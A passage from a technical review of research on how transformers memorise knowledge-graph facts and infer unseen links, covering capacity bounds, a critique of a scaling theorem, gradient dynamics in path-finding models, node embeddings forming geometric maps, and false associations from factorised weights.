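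Tuning can change the required size too. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) searched for the smallest one-layer transformer that could memorise a set of triples. With 1,560 or more random triples, they found that it stored 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter, including embedding parameters. In another dataset, one of the three relations was always the composition of the other two, so a third of the triples followed from the rest.

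When Basareh and colleagues tuned only the learning rate and batch size, data with this structure needed no fewer parameters than random data. When they also tuned weight decay and the learning-rate schedule, the structured data needed a smaller model at every dataset size from 360 triples upwards. Their models only had to reproduce triples seen in training, so this doesn't show that the smaller models could infer new ones. Still, Wang, Tan and colleagues used one learning rate and no weight decay for models from 0.3 million to 1.3 billion parameters, so better tuning might give a different number from 124.

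### Testing Theorem 4

Theorem 4 claims that the optimal size is proportional to the graph search entropy, up to constant factors. Its proof uses an intermediate quantity,

$$C(G)=\sum_x H(Y\mid X=x),$$

which adds up, over all heads $x$, the uncertainty about the tail $Y$. The proof tries to show that the optimal size is proportional to $C(G)$, and then that $C(G)$ is proportional to $H(G)$.

The lower bound on model size follows almost directly from an assumption about how much a model must store. In the appendix, Wang, Tan and colleagues assume that, because the entities have random names, a model with nearly the best possible loss must store a number of bits at least proportional to $C(G)$. They also assume that a model with $N$ parameters can store at most a number of bits proportional to $N$. Together, these assumptions imply that $N$ must be at least proportional to $C(G)$.

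Random names do not justify that assumption. The entropy $H(Y\mid X=x)$ measures how unpredictable the tail is, which can differ greatly from the amount a model must store to predict it as well as possible. Suppose each of 1,000 heads leads to any of 1,024 tails with equal probability. Then $C(G)$ is 10,000 bits, but a model only has to learn that all the tails are equally likely. Now suppose each of 10,000 heads has exactly one tail, chosen at random. Then $C(G)$ is zero, but storing the tails takes about 133,000 bits.

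The upper bound has a similar weakness. The slides assume that the required predictions need only $O(H(G))$ parameters, and the appendix assumes that a suitable one-layer attention network exists. The network it describes has memory entries that encode the probabilities of each head entity's possible tails, and attention retrieves these entries when the head entity appears in the prompt. This is a lookup table that already contains the answers to the test questions. It doesn't combine facts, so its size doesn't show how many parameters a model needs to infer those answers from other triples.

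The lookup table also needs parameters for the entities' codes and for an output matrix, and these can exceed the part proportional to $C(G)$. If each head had only one random tail, they would have to account for all of the storage. The appendix lists extra assumptions that would exclude such cases, including a minimum uncertainty for every head.

The theorem also ignores the relation when it measures uncertainty about the tail. $C(G)$ conditions only on the head, but the test prompt contains both the head and the relation. In the triangle, A has two possible tails, but adding "clockwise" narrows them to B. Conditioning on both the head and the relation would reduce the triangle's $C(G)$ from 3 bits to zero.

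The final step, from $C(G)$ to graph search entropy, replaces the uncertainty about a path with the uncertainty about its endpoint. The lemma for the path relies on two assumptions, S1 and S2, that the appendix does not define. Even if the lemma is right, the two uncertainties can differ, because many paths can share an endpoint. For country A, with two neighbours in continent X and one in continent Y, the uncertainty about the path is $\log_2 3=1.58$ bits, but the uncertainty about the continent is only 0.92 bits. If all three neighbours were in X, the uncertainty about the path would still be 1.58 bits, but there would be none about the continent. Path aggregation should also work best in this case, because every path supports the same answer.

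The proof also applies a rate defined for infinitely long walks to rules of two to four steps. It allows an error of constant size, which for such short paths could be as large as the entropy. It then absorbs the average rule length into the constants, although *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* found that the data requirement grows exponentially with the number of hops. The evidence for the linear law is therefore the regression and the check on FB15K-237.

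### Inference from single triples

In these experiments, models trained only on single triples infer missing edges. This is hard to reconcile with the sharp gain that Wang, Amayuelas and colleagues found from walks longer than one triple.

Packing several walks into one chunk, which may have helped the 2024 models, can't explain this, because each training example evidently contained one triple. With one triple per example, 10,000 steps of 1,024 examples each amount to 33 passes through FB15K-237, close to the 30 or so that Wang, Tan and colleagues report.

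Perhaps longer walks make rules easier to learn but aren't necessary, which would reconcile the studies. The models would then be aggregating concatenated paths, possibly using entity vectors like those of TransE. They would have to build such vectors in their layers, because they read entity names character by character.

Some correct answers may also need no chain. In the synthetic graphs, each entity takes part in only a few kinds of relation, so a model could learn which entities appear as tails of "located in" and rule out the others. The 2025 description does not specify how the researchers chose the nine wrong options. If they drew them at random, and a tenth of all entities could be tails of the relation, a model that guessed among the plausible options would be right 65% of the time. Accuracy well above the 10% expected from random guessing is therefore weak evidence of inference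 unless it also exceeds the accuracy of this strategy.

A direct test would be to train the same models on one graph in two formats, single triples and longer walks, with each triple appearing equally often. Because the graph search entropy is the same in both cases, the law predicts the same optimal model size. If longer walks reduced the optimal size, the number of parameters needed would depend on how the text presents the graph as well as on the graph.

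## What gradient training stores from observed paths

The format of the training text clearly matters when a model learns to write paths through a graph. *ALPINE*, by Wang, Shen and colleagues, calculates how each training path changes a simple model's weights. It concludes that next-token training stores the graph's edges, but stores which nodes lead to a target only to the extent that training paths to that target show it.

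As before, a training sequence such as "1 3 1 2 3" lists a source, 1, and a target, 3, followed by the path 1, 2, 3. Given a new pair, such as "1 5", the model must generate the path without backtracking.

A hand-written program could solve this task with two matrices. The adjacency matrix $A$ marks the graph's edges, and the reachability matrix $R$ has a 1 at $(t,k)$ if some path leads from $k$ to the target $t$. From node $i$, the program moves to a random node $k$ for which $A_{i,k}$ and $R_{t,k}$ are both 1, so it never enters a dead end.

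### A transformer that combines the two tables

Theorem 2 of *ALPINE* states that, for any graph, some transformer with one layer and one attention head can carry out this procedure with arbitrarily small error. The proof sets the weights by hand.

Every token gets its own coordinate in the embedding, and an extra coordinate marks the second position, which holds the target. This mark is very large, so all the attention goes to the target. The value matrix contains $cR$ for some large number $c$, so attention outputs the target's row of $R$, multiplied by $c$.

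The feed-forward part receives this row plus a 1 in the current node's coordinate. The current node leads to the target, so its entry is $c+1$, while every other entry is 0 or $c$. Subtracting $c$ and replacing negative numbers with zero leaves only the current node. The feed-forward part then looks up that node's row of $A$ and multiplies it by $c$.

When the model adds the two rows, nodes that satisfy both conditions get a logit of $2c$, and all others get at most $c+1$. With $c=10$, the gap is at least 9, so each valid next node is at least 8,000 times as likely as any invalid one. Such weights therefore exist, but the proof doesn't show that training finds them.

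### How training moves the weights

To study training, Wang, Shen and colleagues simplified the model. They fixed all attention on the target, replaced the feed-forward part with a single matrix $W^M$, and gave every token its own coordinate. The logit of a possible next node $k$ is then

$$z_k=W^M_{i,k}+W^V_{j,k},$$

where $i$ is the current node, $j$ is the target and $W^V$ is the value matrix. Let $N_{i,j,k}$ be the number of times that the training paths move from $i$ to $k$ on the way to $j$, and let $N_{i,j}$ be the total over all $k$. The loss is

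$$\ell=-\sum_{i,j,k}N_{i,j,k}\log P(k\mid i,j),$$

where $P$ is the softmax of the logits. Its derivative with respect to one of the target's weights is

$$\frac{\partial\ell}{\partial W^V_{j,k}}=\sum_i N_{i,j}\,P(k\mid i,j)-\sum_i N_{i,j,k}.$$

This is the number of times the model expects $k$ as the next node on paths to $j$, minus the number of times $k$ actually is the next node. Gradient descent lowers the weight if the difference is positive and raises it if the difference is negative. Theorem 3 in the paper's final version distinguishes three cases:

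| Training paths to target $j$ | Derivative for $W^V_{j,k}$ | Effect on the weight |
|---|---|---|
| There are none | Zero | None |
| Some exist, but never move to $k$ | Always positive | Keeps falling |
| At least one moves to $k$ | Negative once the weight is low enough | Cannot fall without limit |

The same cases apply to $W^M$, with the current node in place of the target. Training therefore tends to separate the edges in the training paths from all other pairs of nodes. These edges form the observed adjacency matrix. The observed reachability matrix has a 1 at $(t,k)$ if some training sequence with target $t$ includes $k$ on its path after the source.

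Observed reachability omits many of the relations that the training paths imply. The sequence "1 3 1 2 3" records that 2 leads to 3, but not that 1 does, because the path starts at node 1 and never moves to it. In the sequence "0 9 0 2 3 9", the path runs from 2 to 3, but the model doesn't record that 2 leads to 3, because the target is 9. Observed reachability also omits chains whose edges appear only in separate sequences.

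In a test on a ten-node graph, Wang, Shen and colleagues trained the simplified model only on single edges, including those from 5 to 6, 6 to 7, 7 to 8 and 8 to 9. The learned $W^M$ matched the graph's edges, but $W^V$ did not encode that node 5 leads to 8 or 9.

### A worked example

In one example, a graph has a single route, from 1 through 2, 3 and 4 to 5, and the training sequences are "1 3 1 2 3" and "3 5 3 4 5", which together contain all four edges. For the query "1 5", the model first repeats the source, node 1, and then has to choose node 2.

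If all weights start at zero and only the five nodes are candidates, each node has a probability of 1/5. The training paths leave node 1 once, for node 2, so one gradient step of size 1 raises $W^M_{1,2}$ by $1-1/5=0.8$ and lowers the other weights in that row by 0.2. Two predictions have target 5, and their correct answers are nodes 4 and 5. Each node's predicted probabilities sum to 0.4 over these two predictions, so the same step raises the target-5 weights for nodes 4 and 5 by 0.6 and lowers the other three by 0.4.

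| Candidate | Weight from current node 1 | Weight from target 5 | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.2 | −0.4 | −0.6 |
| 2 | +0.8 | −0.4 | +0.4 |
| 3 | −0.2 | −0.4 | −0.6 |
| 4 | −0.2 | +0.6 | +0.4 |
| 5 | −0.2 | +0.6 | +0.4 |

The adjacency weights favour node 2. The weights for target 5 favour nodes 4 and 5 and lower the probability of node 2, although 2 leads to 5. No training path to 5 passes through 2, so any probability the model gives to 2 when the target is 5 increases the loss. The model ends up giving nodes 2, 4 and 5 a probability of 27% each.

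With more training, $W^V_{5,2}$ keeps falling, but the model comes to prefer node 2. Node 2's probability is about 63% after 100 such steps and 79% after 1,000. The weights for target 5 don't distinguish node 4 from node 5, so the adjacency weights have to grow until they can determine which comes next. They eventually outweigh the target's weights, and the model then prefers node 2 because it is node 1's only neighbour.

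Suppose node 1 also has an edge to a dead end, node 6, and the model learns this edge from the sequence "1 6 1 6". The target's weights for 2 and 6 fall by the same amount, so they don't favor the node that leads to 5. Missing reachability information does the most harm where the route branches, and the signs in Theorem 3 alone don't determine which node the model will choose.

### What the theorem assumes

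*ALPINE* supports some of its simplifications with measurements on ordinary one-layer transformers. As the theorem assumes, these models concentrated their attention on the target, especially when the embeddings were large enough for the graph. The theorem also assumes that the current node and the target contribute separately to the logits. In the trained models, the sum of the feed-forward part's responses to each alone was similar to its response to both together, with an average cosine similarity between 0.87 and 0.93 (1 would mean the same direction).

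The assumption that every token has its own coordinate matters more for inference. It gives each pair of nodes an independent weight, so what the model learns about one node can't carry over to a similar one. Real models represent tokens as vectors with far fewer coordinates than there are tokens, and similarities between nodes' vectors could let these models succeed on unseen paths.

A later paper by several of the same researchers drops this assumption. In *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025), Wang, Shen and colleagues assume only that the output depends on the current node and the target. They show that the loss is lowest when the model reproduces the frequencies in the training paths:

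$$P(k\mid i,j)=\frac{N_{i,j,k}}{N_{i,j}}.$$

If no training path to $j$ leaves from $i$, any output for that pair fits the training data equally well. The query "1 5" is such a case, so the loss alone doesn't rule out the correct answer. The wrong preference for nodes 4 and 5 arises because the simplified model adds a weight for the current node to a weight for the target.

### Tests on concatenated paths

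Wang, Shen and colleagues trained transformers with one to six layers on random graphs of 100 to 500 nodes, in which no path returns to its start. The training data included every edge as a one-step path, plus 20 random paths for each more distant pair of nodes in the training set. With 120 numbers per embedding, the models wrote valid paths for over 95% of new pairs in graphs of 100 or 200 nodes, but usually for only 80% to 90% in graphs of 400 or 500.

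They then sorted the test pairs by degree. A pair has degree 0 if the training data records the source as leading to the target, and degree 1 if it records this only for one of the source's neighbours. Degree 2 means the model must follow two edges to reach a node recorded as leading to the target, and degree 3 covers the remaining pairs. In the worked example, "1 5" has degree 3 because node 4 is the first such node on the path.

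Accuracy was much lower from degree 2 onwards, even with six layers and six attention heads. In *Understanding and Enhancing the Planning Capability of Language Models via Multi-Token Prediction*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with one-layer models on 100-node graphs. They trained on only 10% of the connected pairs, plus all the single edges. Accuracy was 92.6% at degree 0, 86.6% at degree 1, 63.8% at degree 2 and 30.8% at degree 3.

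Higher-degree pairs probably also need longer paths, which give the model more chances to make a mistake, so missing reachability may not explain the whole decline. The weights provide more direct evidence. In *ALPINE*'s graphs of 100 and 200 nodes, the average weight for pairs that were connected but not observed was almost the same as for unconnected pairs, while observed pairs had clearly higher weights.

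An accuracy of 64% at degree 2 is consistent with this, because a model that has stored only the edges will sometimes choose a neighbour that happens to lead to the target, as in the worked example. Comparing the 64% with the accuracy of a walker that follows real edges at random would show how much of it is luck.

These results favour the reading of path aggregation that counts only paths in the text, because models that used every path in the graph should have stored the unobserved connections too. That reading needs some adjustment, however. At degree 1, the models succeed by joining an edge from one sequence to the end of a path from another, so the whole chain need not appear in one sequence. A chain that does appear in one sequence may also not be stored in $W^V$ if it ends before the target. The task has no relation labels, so the models learn no rules, and the results may not carry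 over to edge completion.

*ALPINE*'s more realistic test used Blocksworld, a planning puzzle about stacking coloured blocks. Four blocks can be arranged in 73 ways. Each arrangement is a node, and each legal move is an edge. Wang, Shen and colleagues trained models on 80% of the pairs of arrangements and tested them on the rest. One-layer models came close to 100% accuracy with embeddings of 30, 60 or 120 numbers.

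This success isn't evidence of concatenation, since none of the test pairs had degree 2 or more. But the trained model's weights did reflect a gap in observed reachability, as they were noticeably lower for the 24 arrangements that never appear in the middle of a training path. In these arrangements, all four blocks form a single stack, so the only legal move is to put the top block on the table. A path through one of them would have to return to the previous arrangement, and the training paths contain no loops.

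Zhong and colleagues made Blocksworld harder by limiting the training data. The next-token model reached 45.6% with 100 training paths of each length and 77.9% with 500.

### From A to B, and from B to C

*Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) is mainly about why a model trained on sentences that relate two entities may learn "A is the parent of B" but fail to learn "B is the child of A". It also applies the same analysis of training dynamics to chains. The training data contains "A → B" and "B → C" as separate sentences, and the test prompt is "A ⇝", where ⇝ stands for an indirect connection.

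Theorem 4 of Zhu and colleagues covers a one-layer transformer in which every entity and relation is one token. As training continues, the probabilities of B after "A →" and of C after "B →" approach 1. But the probability of C after "A ⇝" never exceeds $1/M$, where $M$ is the vocabulary size, so the model does no better than a random guess. They call this intransitivity, because raising the weights from A to B and from B to C need not raise the weight from A to C. They add that a model might learn the indirect connection if both steps appeared in one training sequence.

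The theorem holds partly because the model is so limited. The last token of the prompt doesn't attend to itself, and nothing else passes its content to the output. In a two-token prompt, the last token is the relation, so the prediction depends only on the entity:

$$P(x\mid x_1,x_2)=\frac{\exp Y_{x_1,x}}{\sum_{x'}\exp Y_{x_1,x'}},$$

where $Y$ is the matrix of learned weights between tokens. The relation $x_2$ doesn't appear on the right-hand side. Once the model has learned to answer B after "A →", it must also answer B after "A ⇝". It couldn't learn both "A → B" and "A ⇝ C" even if the training text stated both. The theorem therefore shows that separate facts need not combine, but it gives little information about models that can tell relations apart.

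In experiments on larger transformers, Zhu and colleagues also found that a 24-layer model learned the training sentences almost perfectly but did no better than chance on the reversed ones. Reversing a sentence is a different inference from the two-step chain.

### Random walks on a circle

Proposition 2.1, the main derivation behind path aggregation, assumes that the model has learned the distribution of the random walks. Shi and Cao (2025), in *Towards Understanding Transformers in Learning Random Walks*, prove that gradient descent can achieve this for a simple walk, in which a walker on a circle of $K$ nodes moves clockwise with probability $p$ and anticlockwise otherwise. A one-layer transformer predicts the walker's next position from the positions so far.

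If $p$ is strictly between 0 and 1 and the walks are long enough, the model reaches the best possible accuracy, which is the larger of $p$ and $1-p$. Nearly all of its attention goes to the latest position, and its value matrix becomes proportional to the table of one-step transition probabilities. In an experiment with six nodes and $p=0.5$, accuracy came close to the 50% maximum.

When the walk always moves in the same direction ($p$ is 0 or 1) and the visible positions make up a whole number of laps, the model's accuracy stays at $1/K$ for any loss function, learning rate and training time. With six nodes, it stayed near 17%. This happens even though a walk in one direction should be easier to predict.

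The failure comes from starting all the weights at zero. Attention then spreads equally over all earlier positions, so the model receives only their average. After complete laps, the walker has visited every node equally often, so the average is the same wherever the next step leads. The first update therefore raises all the entries of the value matrix by the same amount. Attention stays equal across positions, and every later update has the same problem. Small random starting weights break this symmetry. Even so, in Shi and Cao's experiment, training on the deterministic walk had not reached full accuracy after 1,000 steps, while training on the random walk came close to its maximum accuracy after about 400.

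Suitable weights exist for the deterministic walk too, so this obstacle concerns how training starts. The same problem can occur with words. Shi and Cao trained the model on two questions that differ only in the order of "apple" and "orange", which changes the answer. Accuracy was still around 50% after 100 steps.

The successful case is more informative about path aggregation. The trained model has learned the distribution of the walks, as Proposition 2.1 requires, but its weights store only single steps, and nothing in training would lead it to add up the probabilities of longer sequences. Learning the walks is therefore not enough to make a model aggregate paths.

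### Deeper models and other training objectives

The proofs in all three analyses cover only very shallow models. Zhu and colleagues leave deeper transformers to future work, as do Shi and Cao. In experiments, Zhong and colleagues found, as *ALPINE* had, that adding layers and attention heads brought only marginal gains on concatenated paths.

Zhong and colleagues got a larger improvement by changing the objective so that models learned to predict the next two nodes instead of one. The models still wrote paths one node at a time. An extra matrix turns the prediction for the next node into one for the node after it, and this matrix gradually learns the graph's edges.

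Suppose the training sequences are "1 3 1 2 3" and "7 5 7 6 3 4 5". On the path from 7 to 5, the node two steps after 7 is 3. If the model gives 3 too little probability, training raises the weights of all nodes that the extra matrix links to 3. One of them is node 2, whose edge to 3 occurs only in the other sequence. The model therefore starts to store that 2 leads to 5, which no training path shows. The same update slightly raises the weight for an edge from 7 to 2, which doesn't exist.

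Zhong and colleagues also studied a simplified model in which they fixed the extra matrix to the graph's true edges. In that model, the benefit was larger than this side effect. The average reachability weight was 0.63 for observed pairs, 0.34 for unobserved pairs that the method could in theory learn, and about zero for the rest. False edges of the expected kind had an average weight of 0.16, compared with 1.90 for real edges.

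In full models, the simplest version of two-node prediction, which uses an extra matrix, raised accuracy at degree 2 from 63.8% to 66.4%. A version that replaced the matrix with a six-layer network and also received the true next node during training reached 72.6% at degree 2 and 43.8% at degree 3. But on graphs of 300 nodes with 120 numbers per embedding, predicting two nodes did worse than ordinary training at degree 2, with 50.1% accuracy compared with 56.2%.

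Reinforcement learning lets the model learn from paths it generates itself, after it has first trained on given paths. *Benefits and Pitfalls* studies two such methods. In policy gradient, the model gets a reward of 1 for a valid path and 0 otherwise, and the paper proves that the loss is then the same as the next-token loss on the valid paths that the model generated. The gains come from new training data, since a path from 1 to 5 that the model finds by chance becomes an observed path. Test accuracy improved, whereas more training on the original paths made it worse. But without a penalty for moving away from the original model, the model eventually wrote only one path for each pair, and its test accuracy declined again.

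Q-learning can store reachability that the original paths don't show. It trains the logit of each step towards the reward for that step plus the highest logit available at the next node. The model gets 1 for reaching the target and loses 1 for any step that doesn't follow an edge. If the target is 5, the step from 4 to 5 is worth 1. The step from 3 to 4 then also becomes worth 1, and so on back to node 1. The researchers prove that the logit for moving from $j$ to $k$ on the way to another node $i$ converges to

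$$A_{j,k}+R_{i,k}-1,$$

with the graph's true adjacency and reachability. In their experiments, Q-learning had clearly better test accuracy than policy gradient. When they rewarded only complete valid paths, accuracy fell to nearly zero.

The proof requires the model to keep trying every combination of target, current node and next node, and the model learns which edges exist from the penalty. Next-token training on fixed text includes neither this exploration nor such a penalty.

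## How node embeddings capture distant relations

The proofs in the previous section treat nodes as unrelated labels. If a model instead gives similar vectors to nodes from the same part of a graph, it can relate two entities that never occur together by comparing their vectors, without following a path between them when it answers.

### A sum over walks inside a dot product

An exact formula links walks to vectors for DeepWalk, an older method closely related to Node2Vec. DeepWalk generates random walks and collects the pairs of nodes that occur within a fixed number of steps (the window) of each other. Its training method, skip-gram with negative sampling, raises the dot product of the two vectors for each of these pairs and lowers it for randomly drawn pairs, the negative samples. Qiu, Dong and colleagues (2017) derived the formula for the values these dot products approach in *Network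 Embedding as Matrix Factorization*.

If the walks are very long and the vectors have enough dimensions to produce any set of values, the dot product for nodes $i$ and $j$ approaches $\log M_{ij}$, where

$$M_{ij}=\frac{\mathrm{vol}(G)}{bT}\cdot\frac{1}{d_j}\sum_{r=1}^{T}(P^r)_{ij}.$$

Here $d_j$ is the number of edges at $j$, $\mathrm{vol}(G)$ is the sum of $d_j$ over all nodes, $T$ is the window and $b$ is the number of negative samples per pair. The matrix $P$ holds the one-step transition probabilities, so $(P^r)_{ij}$ is the probability that a walk of $r$ steps from $i$ ends at $j$. The formula therefore sums the probabilities of all walks of up to $T$ steps between the two nodes. Unlike path aggregation, it ignores relation labels and weights every length equally.

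Take the undirected chain a–b–c–d, with a window of 2 and one negative sample. The nodes have 1, 2, 2 and 1 edges, so the total is 6. One step from a always leads to b. Two steps lead back to a or on to c, with probability 1/2 each. This gives

$$M_{ab}=\tfrac62\cdot\tfrac12\cdot1=1.5,\qquad M_{ac}=\tfrac62\cdot\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12=0.75,\qquad M_{ad}=0.$$

(The proof excludes chains like this one, in which every step switches between the groups {a, c} and {b, d}. But the averages over a long walk are the same here.)

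With one negative sample, a value of 1 means that two nodes occur near each other as often as they would by chance. The value for a and c is below 1, and its logarithm is −0.29. For a and d, the logarithm is minus infinity, which no pair of vectors can produce. Qiu and colleagues avoid this problem in their own method by raising every value below 1 to 1 before taking logarithms. In this chain, that would give both pairs the same value.

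The formula explains less about training on separate facts. The association between a and c exists only because the two nodes occur within two steps of each other on a walk. With a window of 1, which amounts to training on single edges, $M_{ab}$ is 3 and both $M_{ac}$ and $M_{ad}$ are zero. Vectors that fit these values exactly do not indicate that c is closer to a than d is.

An inexact fit can contain more information about distant relations than an exact one. Suppose a, b, c and d have the values 1, 0.5, −0.5 and −1. Replacing each node's value with the average over its neighbours halves all four values. For example, b's neighbours average (1 − 0.5)/2 = 0.25. A pattern that averaging only rescales is an eigenvector of $P$, and the scaling factor, here 0.5, is its eigenvalue. The edges alone determine this pattern, yet its values put the nodes in their order along the chain. Multiplying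 a's value by each of the others gives 0.5 for b, −0.5 for c and −1 for d, so a model that stored only this pattern would rank c above d even if neither had appeared with a in its training data.

The chain has three other patterns: a constant one with eigenvalue 1, one with eigenvalue −0.5, and an alternating one (1, −1, 1, −1) with eigenvalue −1. Together, the four patterns reproduce the edges exactly. Keeping only those with large positive eigenvalues loses detail but preserves the overall shape. Qiu and colleagues show that longer windows have this effect because they replace each eigenvalue $\lambda$ with the average of $\lambda,\lambda^2,\dots,\lambda^T$, where $T$ is the window length. A window of length 2 changes 0.5 to 0.375, −0.5 to −0.125 and −1 to 0.

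### A lookup table or a map

Noroozizadeh and colleagues found that transformers can form such a map from single edges. In what they call associative memory, each node's vector $\Phi(u)$ is arbitrary and a separate matrix $W$ stores the edges, so the logit for $v$ after $u$ is $\Phi(u)^\top W\,\Phi(v)$. In geometric memory, the simplest form of the logit is $\Phi(u)\cdot\Phi(v)$, which reflects how close two nodes are even if they share no edge. They compare associative memory to a table of bordering countries and geometric memory to an atlas.

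Their main test is the path-star task from the first section, in which the model must write the route from the root to a given leaf. The training data contains each edge in both directions and the full routes to 75% of the leaves. The routes to the other leaves share only the root with the training routes.

With a lookup table, the model would have to trace the branch back from the leaf, one lookup at a time, before it could choose the first step out of the root. This should be very hard to learn, because the loss barely falls until the whole sequence of lookups works. When researchers list the edges in the prompt instead, transformers do no better than guessing, even on graphs with 2 to 20 branches.

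A 12-layer transformer succeeded on far larger graphs when the edges were stored in its weights. The three main graphs had 20,001, 50,001 and 90,001 nodes. The smallest had 5,000 branches and the others had 10,000, so the chance of guessing the right branch was 1 in 5,000 or 1 in 10,000. Accuracy on unseen routes was far above chance, and was as high as 100% on graphs of about 50,000 nodes. The model for the 90,001-node graph, whose routes have ten nodes each, was about twice as wide. Mamba, a sequence model without attention, also succeeded.

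The later nodes of a route might have helped the model learn the first step. To rule this out, the researchers trained the model on the edges and only the first step of each route, and it still chose the right branch for unseen leaves. The model failed when they froze the embeddings at their random starting values, even after 50,000 passes through the data. This suggests that the model needs learned embeddings for the task, though one failed setup doesn't prove that a model could never learn the lookups.

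As expected, a leaf's vector is closer to the vector of the first node on its own branch than to those of the first nodes on other branches. Choosing the branch then takes one comparison instead of a long series of lookups.

The accuracy alone doesn't favour geometry over path aggregation, because a sum over walks would also choose the right branch. In the graph with ten-node routes, the direct walk from a leaf back to the first node of its branch has eight steps and a probability of 1/128, if each step is equally likely to go to any neighbour. The shortest walk to any other branch's first node is 20,000 times less likely. The evidence for geometry therefore comes from the embeddings and from the failure when they were frozen.

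### Single edges and reverse edges

The map forms even when the training data contains no routes. In transformers trained only on edges, leaves were still closest to the first nodes of their own branches. The effect was stronger in Mamba. When Noroozizadeh and colleagues fine-tuned an edge-trained transformer on routes, it briefly reached high accuracy on unseen routes before its performance collapsed. They attribute the collapse to fine-tuning damaging stored facts.

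On the large graphs, writing a route from the root required edges in both directions:

| Edges in the training data | Route from root to leaf | Route from leaf to root |
|---|---|---|
| Both directions | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Away from the root only | Fails | Fails |
| Towards the root only | Fails | Succeeds, mainly on smaller graphs |

Reverse edges also link only adjacent nodes, so adding them doesn't reveal the route. On graphs of about 15 nodes, a map formed with edges in only one direction. Noroozizadeh and colleagues don't know whether large graphs need reverse edges to form the map or to retrieve information from it.

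This may help explain why the models in *ALPINE* did poorly on concatenated paths, since all the edges in their training data ran forwards. Noroozizadeh and colleagues suspect that the models failed because they trained on paths rather than single edges. That difference is less clear, because the training data included every edge as a one-step path.

### Why a map forms at all

To find the source of the geometry, Noroozizadeh and colleagues studied a model made only of embeddings, in which the logit for $v$ after $u$ is $\Phi(u)\cdot\Phi(v)$. They trained it on the edges of small graphs with the usual next-token loss. The embeddings left out the constant pattern and kept mainly the few others with the largest positive eigenvalues, a preference called spectral bias. On a cycle of 15 nodes, the embeddings kept only two patterns.

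Earlier explanations of such a bias depended on the vectors having too few dimensions, a penalty on large weights, or windows longer than one step. None of these conditions held here. The vectors had 100 dimensions, far more than the number of nodes, and training used single edges without a penalty.

The researchers explain the bias through the training update. Let $V$ be the matrix of embeddings, $P$ the graph's transition table as before, and $Q$ the table of the model's predicted probabilities. With learning rate $\eta$, each step changes the embeddings by

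$$\Delta V=\eta\,C\,V,\qquad C=(P-Q)+(P-Q)^{\top}.$$

The vectors start out random and nearly at right angles to each other. If they are also long enough, each node's dot product with itself is by far its largest, so the model predicts that every node follows itself. On a cycle, a pattern with eigenvalue $\lambda$ then changes at the rate $2\lambda-2$, so every pattern except the constant one shrinks. With 15 nodes, the smoothest non-constant patterns have $\lambda=0.91$ and shrink at a rate of 0.17. The patterns closest to alternating between neighbours have $\lambda=-0.98$ and shrink at a rate of 3.96, about 23 times as fast.

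As the patterns shrink, the nodes' vectors become more alike and the model gives more probability to other nodes, which moves the rates towards zero. The rates of the smooth patterns reach zero first, so these patterns stop shrinking. By then, the other patterns have almost disappeared.

The proof of this is incomplete. It assumes that all nodes have about the same number of edges. It also assumes that the softmax leaves the patterns in the dot products unchanged, which the researchers observed but could not derive. Very long training may make all the vectors identical, so one may have to stop training early.

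A larger gap is that this small model has no separate matrix for a lookup table, so it can't explain why deeper models form a map when they could use a table. Noroozizadeh and colleagues reject several possible reasons. The map forms from edges alone, so it doesn't depend on multi-step training examples. Small models with frozen embeddings fit the same edges, so the table doesn't exceed the models' capacity. The map isn't faster to learn, since gradient descent on small graphs found the table in two steps and took 100 or more to find the map. The map isn't more compact either. For the 15-node cycle, their formulas give about 59 bits for a table of the edges in one direction and 87 bits for a two-dimensional map.

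The outcome also depends on the training settings. On the cycle, a small network with small initial embeddings formed a map without regularisation. With larger initial embeddings and a low learning rate, it stored a pure lookup table. Raising the learning rate, weight decay or dropout restored the map. These results support the view that networks tend to form maps, but do not show that all transformers do. Noroozizadeh and colleagues think that transformers' maps are blurrier than those of the embedding-only model because transformers also use some lookup.

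Deeper models sometimes learn alternating patterns as well, which place direct neighbours far apart and nodes two steps apart close together. These patterns make the model less likely to predict that a node follows itself. They usually disappear when the training data includes an edge from each node to itself, because a node can then follow itself.

### Factorised weights and false associations

Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) show in *Generalization or Hallucination?* that a preference for simple structure can produce false inferences as easily as true ones. They fine-tuned five language models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on facts about invented people divided into five groups. The training sentences stated one fact, such as living in Paris, about everyone in a group, but a second fact, such as speaking French, about only 20% of them. The models then had to infer the second fact for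 the other 80%.

When the pairs of facts matched the real world, the correct language had an average rank between 0 and 0.13, where 0 is first place. The other four datasets used arbitrary pairs, such as cities with the wrong languages or professions with colours. A model that guessed at random among the five possible answers would average 2. Of the 20 results on arbitrary pairs, 17 were below 2 and 10 were below 1. The clearest failures were Qwen-2-7B's average ranks of 4.55 for cities with the wrong languages and 3.63 for countries with programming languages. Most of the models therefore learned the false associations, though less reliably than the true ones.

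To explain this, Huang and colleagues analysed a one-layer attention model. A transformer multiplies each input by a value matrix and then by an output matrix. Theorists often merge the two into one, which doesn't change what the model can represent but does change what gradient descent finds. In one experiment, 80 subjects were divided into 20 groups, and the training data gave both facts for one subject per group. Both versions fitted the training data perfectly, but only the version with separate matrices inferred the missing facts.

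A small example shows why. Suppose Alice and Raul both live in Paris, and the training data gives Alice's language but not Raul's. The merged matrix contains these entries, with $x$ unknown:

| | Alice | Raul |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | 1 | 1 |
| French | 1 | $x$ |

Gradient descent on a merged matrix tends towards the solution with the smallest sum of squared entries among those that fit the training data equally well. Here the sum is $3+x^2$, so $x$ is 0 and the model learns nothing about Raul's language. With two separate matrices, gradient descent tends towards the solution whose product has the smallest nuclear norm. The nuclear norm is the sum of a matrix's singular values, and minimising it favours matrices with similar rows. It is 2.24 when $x=0$ and reaches its minimum of 2 when $x=1$, so the model infers that Raul speaks French. If the training data had said that Alice codes in Java,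 the model would infer in the same way that Raul does too.

The theorem states this in terms of margins, the amounts by which the correct answer's logit exceeds the others. If the margins on the training facts are at least 1, then under some regularity conditions, the margin on an unseen second fact is at least

$$\min\{\sqrt{m_{\text{train}}/m_{\text{test}}},\,1\},$$

where $m_{\text{train}}$ and $m_{\text{test}}$ count the people in each group with and without a stated second fact. At 20%, the bound is 0.5. With a merged matrix, the margin over the other possible second facts is zero.

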